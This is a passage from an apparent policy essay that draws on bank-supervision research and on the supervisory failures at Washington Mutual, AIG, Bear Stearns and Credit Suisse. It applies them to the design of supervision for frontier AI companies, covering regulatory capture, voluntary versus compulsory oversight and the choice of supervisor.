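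Supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them, so a simple comparison of banks could make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using the Federal Reserve's division of the United States into 12 districts. The largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. Suppose two similar banks each have $10 billion of assets, but one is the fourth largest in its district and the other is only the fifteenth largest in its own. The first will probably get more of its supervisors' time, for reasons that have little to do with how risky it is.

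Hirtle and colleagues matched the top-ranked banks in their local markets with similar banks that ranked lower in bigger markets. The top-ranked banks, which got more attention from supervisors, had less risky loans and steadier results, and suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This is good evidence that additional attention reduces ordinary risk with little effect on growth or profits, though the matching cannot rule out every other difference between the two sets of banks. Hirtle and colleagues also did not compare supervision of a group with separate supervision of its companies.

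A second test comes from 1983, when the office that supervised thrifts in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas and most of its supervisory staff did not go with it. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that thrifts in the district then took much more risk than comparable thrifts elsewhere, and failed more often and at greater cost. The law had not changed, so the loss of experienced staff is the likely explanation.

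The choice of supervisor matters too. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many American banks on a fixed timetable. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. More banks failed where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones.

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that American supervisors anticipated most bank failures quite accurately. Stricter supervisors made troubled banks admit more losses and pay out less to shareholders, and closed failing banks sooner. These findings fit the record at Bear Stearns and Credit Suisse, where supervisors knew about serious problems but did too little about them.

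This evidence comes from banks that make loans, fail fairly often and report their losses in money. Frontier AI has few companies and no series of catastrophes from which to estimate the effect of supervision. The studies make it plausible that close supervision changes how a company behaves, but they cannot show how much it would reduce a rare and extreme danger.

### Regulatory capture and its remedies

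A supervisor with enough information and power can still act in the interests of the company it supervises, which is known as regulatory capture. Sometimes the cause is material, as when an official hopes for a job at the company. It can also be cultural, because people who spend years among bankers may come to see problems as bankers do.

The OTS's treatment of Washington Mutual, a large thrift that failed in September 2008, looks like regulatory capture. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by a US Senate subcommittee, describes an email from May 2007 in which Reich cancelled lunch with a colleague to have lunch with the thrift's chief executive. He called the thrift his largest constituent. A former OTS official who had gone to work for the thrift said the agency's oversight was "by far the softest" of any federal bank regulator's. The OTS also got its funding from fees paid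 by the companies it supervised, so it would lose income if a large one switched to another regulator.

But lenient regulators have not always been captured by industry. Some OTS officials may sincerely have believed that companies could regulate themselves. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Differences in resources explained some of the leniency, as did the greater weight that state examiners gave to the local economy. Banning examiners from taking jobs in banking would not address either cause.

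Wills lists remedies from finance that an AI supervisor could borrow. One is the New York Fed's five-year limit on postings. Others are doing more work away from the company's offices and making officials wait before they join a company they have supervised. Supervisors can also examine one subject at several companies at once, which makes an unusually lenient team easier to spot. Other agencies can review the team's work, or a staff member can be assigned to argue against its conclusions.

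Most of these remedies have drawbacks. A waiting period, for example, would make it even harder to recruit well-paid AI engineers. American law makes senior bank examiners wait only one year. Overlapping authorities can provide a second opinion, as the New York Fed did on AIG, but they again create the risk that each will leave the work to the other.

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and gave its responsibility for thrifts' parent companies to the Federal Reserve. Groups could no longer choose the OTS as a lenient supervisor, but the change did not guarantee that the Federal Reserve would be strict.

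### What the record suggests for AI

The current American framework for giving the government early access to AI models is voluntary, at least in name. Suppose a regulator offers the example group faster approval of new products, worth $20 million a year, if Parent accepts supervision of the whole group. If the supervisor then asks Lab to postpone a training run, at a cost of $100 million, Parent can save $80 million in the first year by leaving the programme. The supervisor knows this, so it may not ask for the postponement.

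An incentive therefore works best when the supervisor asks for something that is easy for the group to do, and is likely to fail in the most serious disagreements. The obvious solution is to make supervision compulsory. If a legislature will not do that, it could at least keep a group's obligations in force for a year after the group gives notice, so that Parent could not escape an order by resigning.

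AIG chose its supervisor by owning a thrift that was tiny compared with the rest of the group. Parent might do the same by moving Lab's training team to the state with the most lenient regulator. The law should assign a supervisor according to where the group develops and controls its models, and should require both authorities' consent before Parent can change supervisors.

The OTS looked mainly at dangers to AIG's thrift, while the greater danger lay in another part of the group. An AI supervisor's legal purpose should therefore clearly include preventing harm to outsiders by any company that holds the model, not just by Lab.

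A group supervisor may have too few specialists to check what companies report. Suppose it has three people for the example group, as the SEC had for each investment bank. They could read Platform's report that its altered model gave useful help with 30 of 1,000 test requests about weapons, but they would have trouble repeating the test, checking Cloud's records and searching for unlisted copies in the same month. If they did not understand the test, they might conclude that the risk was too small to matter, as the OTS did about AIG's swaps.

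These inferences rest on only a few cases, and the cases do not separate the possible causes neatly.

| | SEC and Bear Stearns | OTS and AIG | FINMA and Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the group choose its supervisor? | Yes | Partly, through the kind of bank it owned | No |
| Was the supervision voluntary? | Yes | No, while AIG owned a thrift | No |
| Did the supervisor have too few specialists? | Yes | Yes | Not the main problem |
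| Did it know of serious weaknesses? | Yes | Some, but not the scale of the swaps | Yes |

The SEC's programme was voluntary, chosen by the banks and short of staff, so its failure does not show which defect mattered most. All the American cases also come from one exceptional crisis. Citigroup was under compulsory Federal Reserve supervision and still needed a government rescue in 2008, so investment banks might have bought too many mortgages even if they had been unable to avoid that supervision.

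The inference about staff has the best support, because the move from Little Rock to Dallas and the comparison of bank rankings both agree with the individual cases. Agarwal and colleagues found large differences in strictness between authorities applying much the same rules, which gives some support to the concern about letting companies choose their supervisors. The case against voluntary supervision is based more on reasoning about incentives than on repeated tests. That reasoning should also apply to AI, because a company's ability to leave does not depend on what it sells.

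The Credit Suisse case is a reason for an AI legislator to expect less from fixing all three defects. Supervision was compulsory, and the supervisor had a clear mandate, inspected the bank regularly and found hundreds of faults, but it still could not get the bank to change in time. For an AI group, the equivalent would be a supervisor that knows Platform has removed the filters and writes to Parent about it several times, but never orders Platform to withdraw the model. The law could require the supervisor to issue that order within a fixed number of days or publish its reasons for not doing so.
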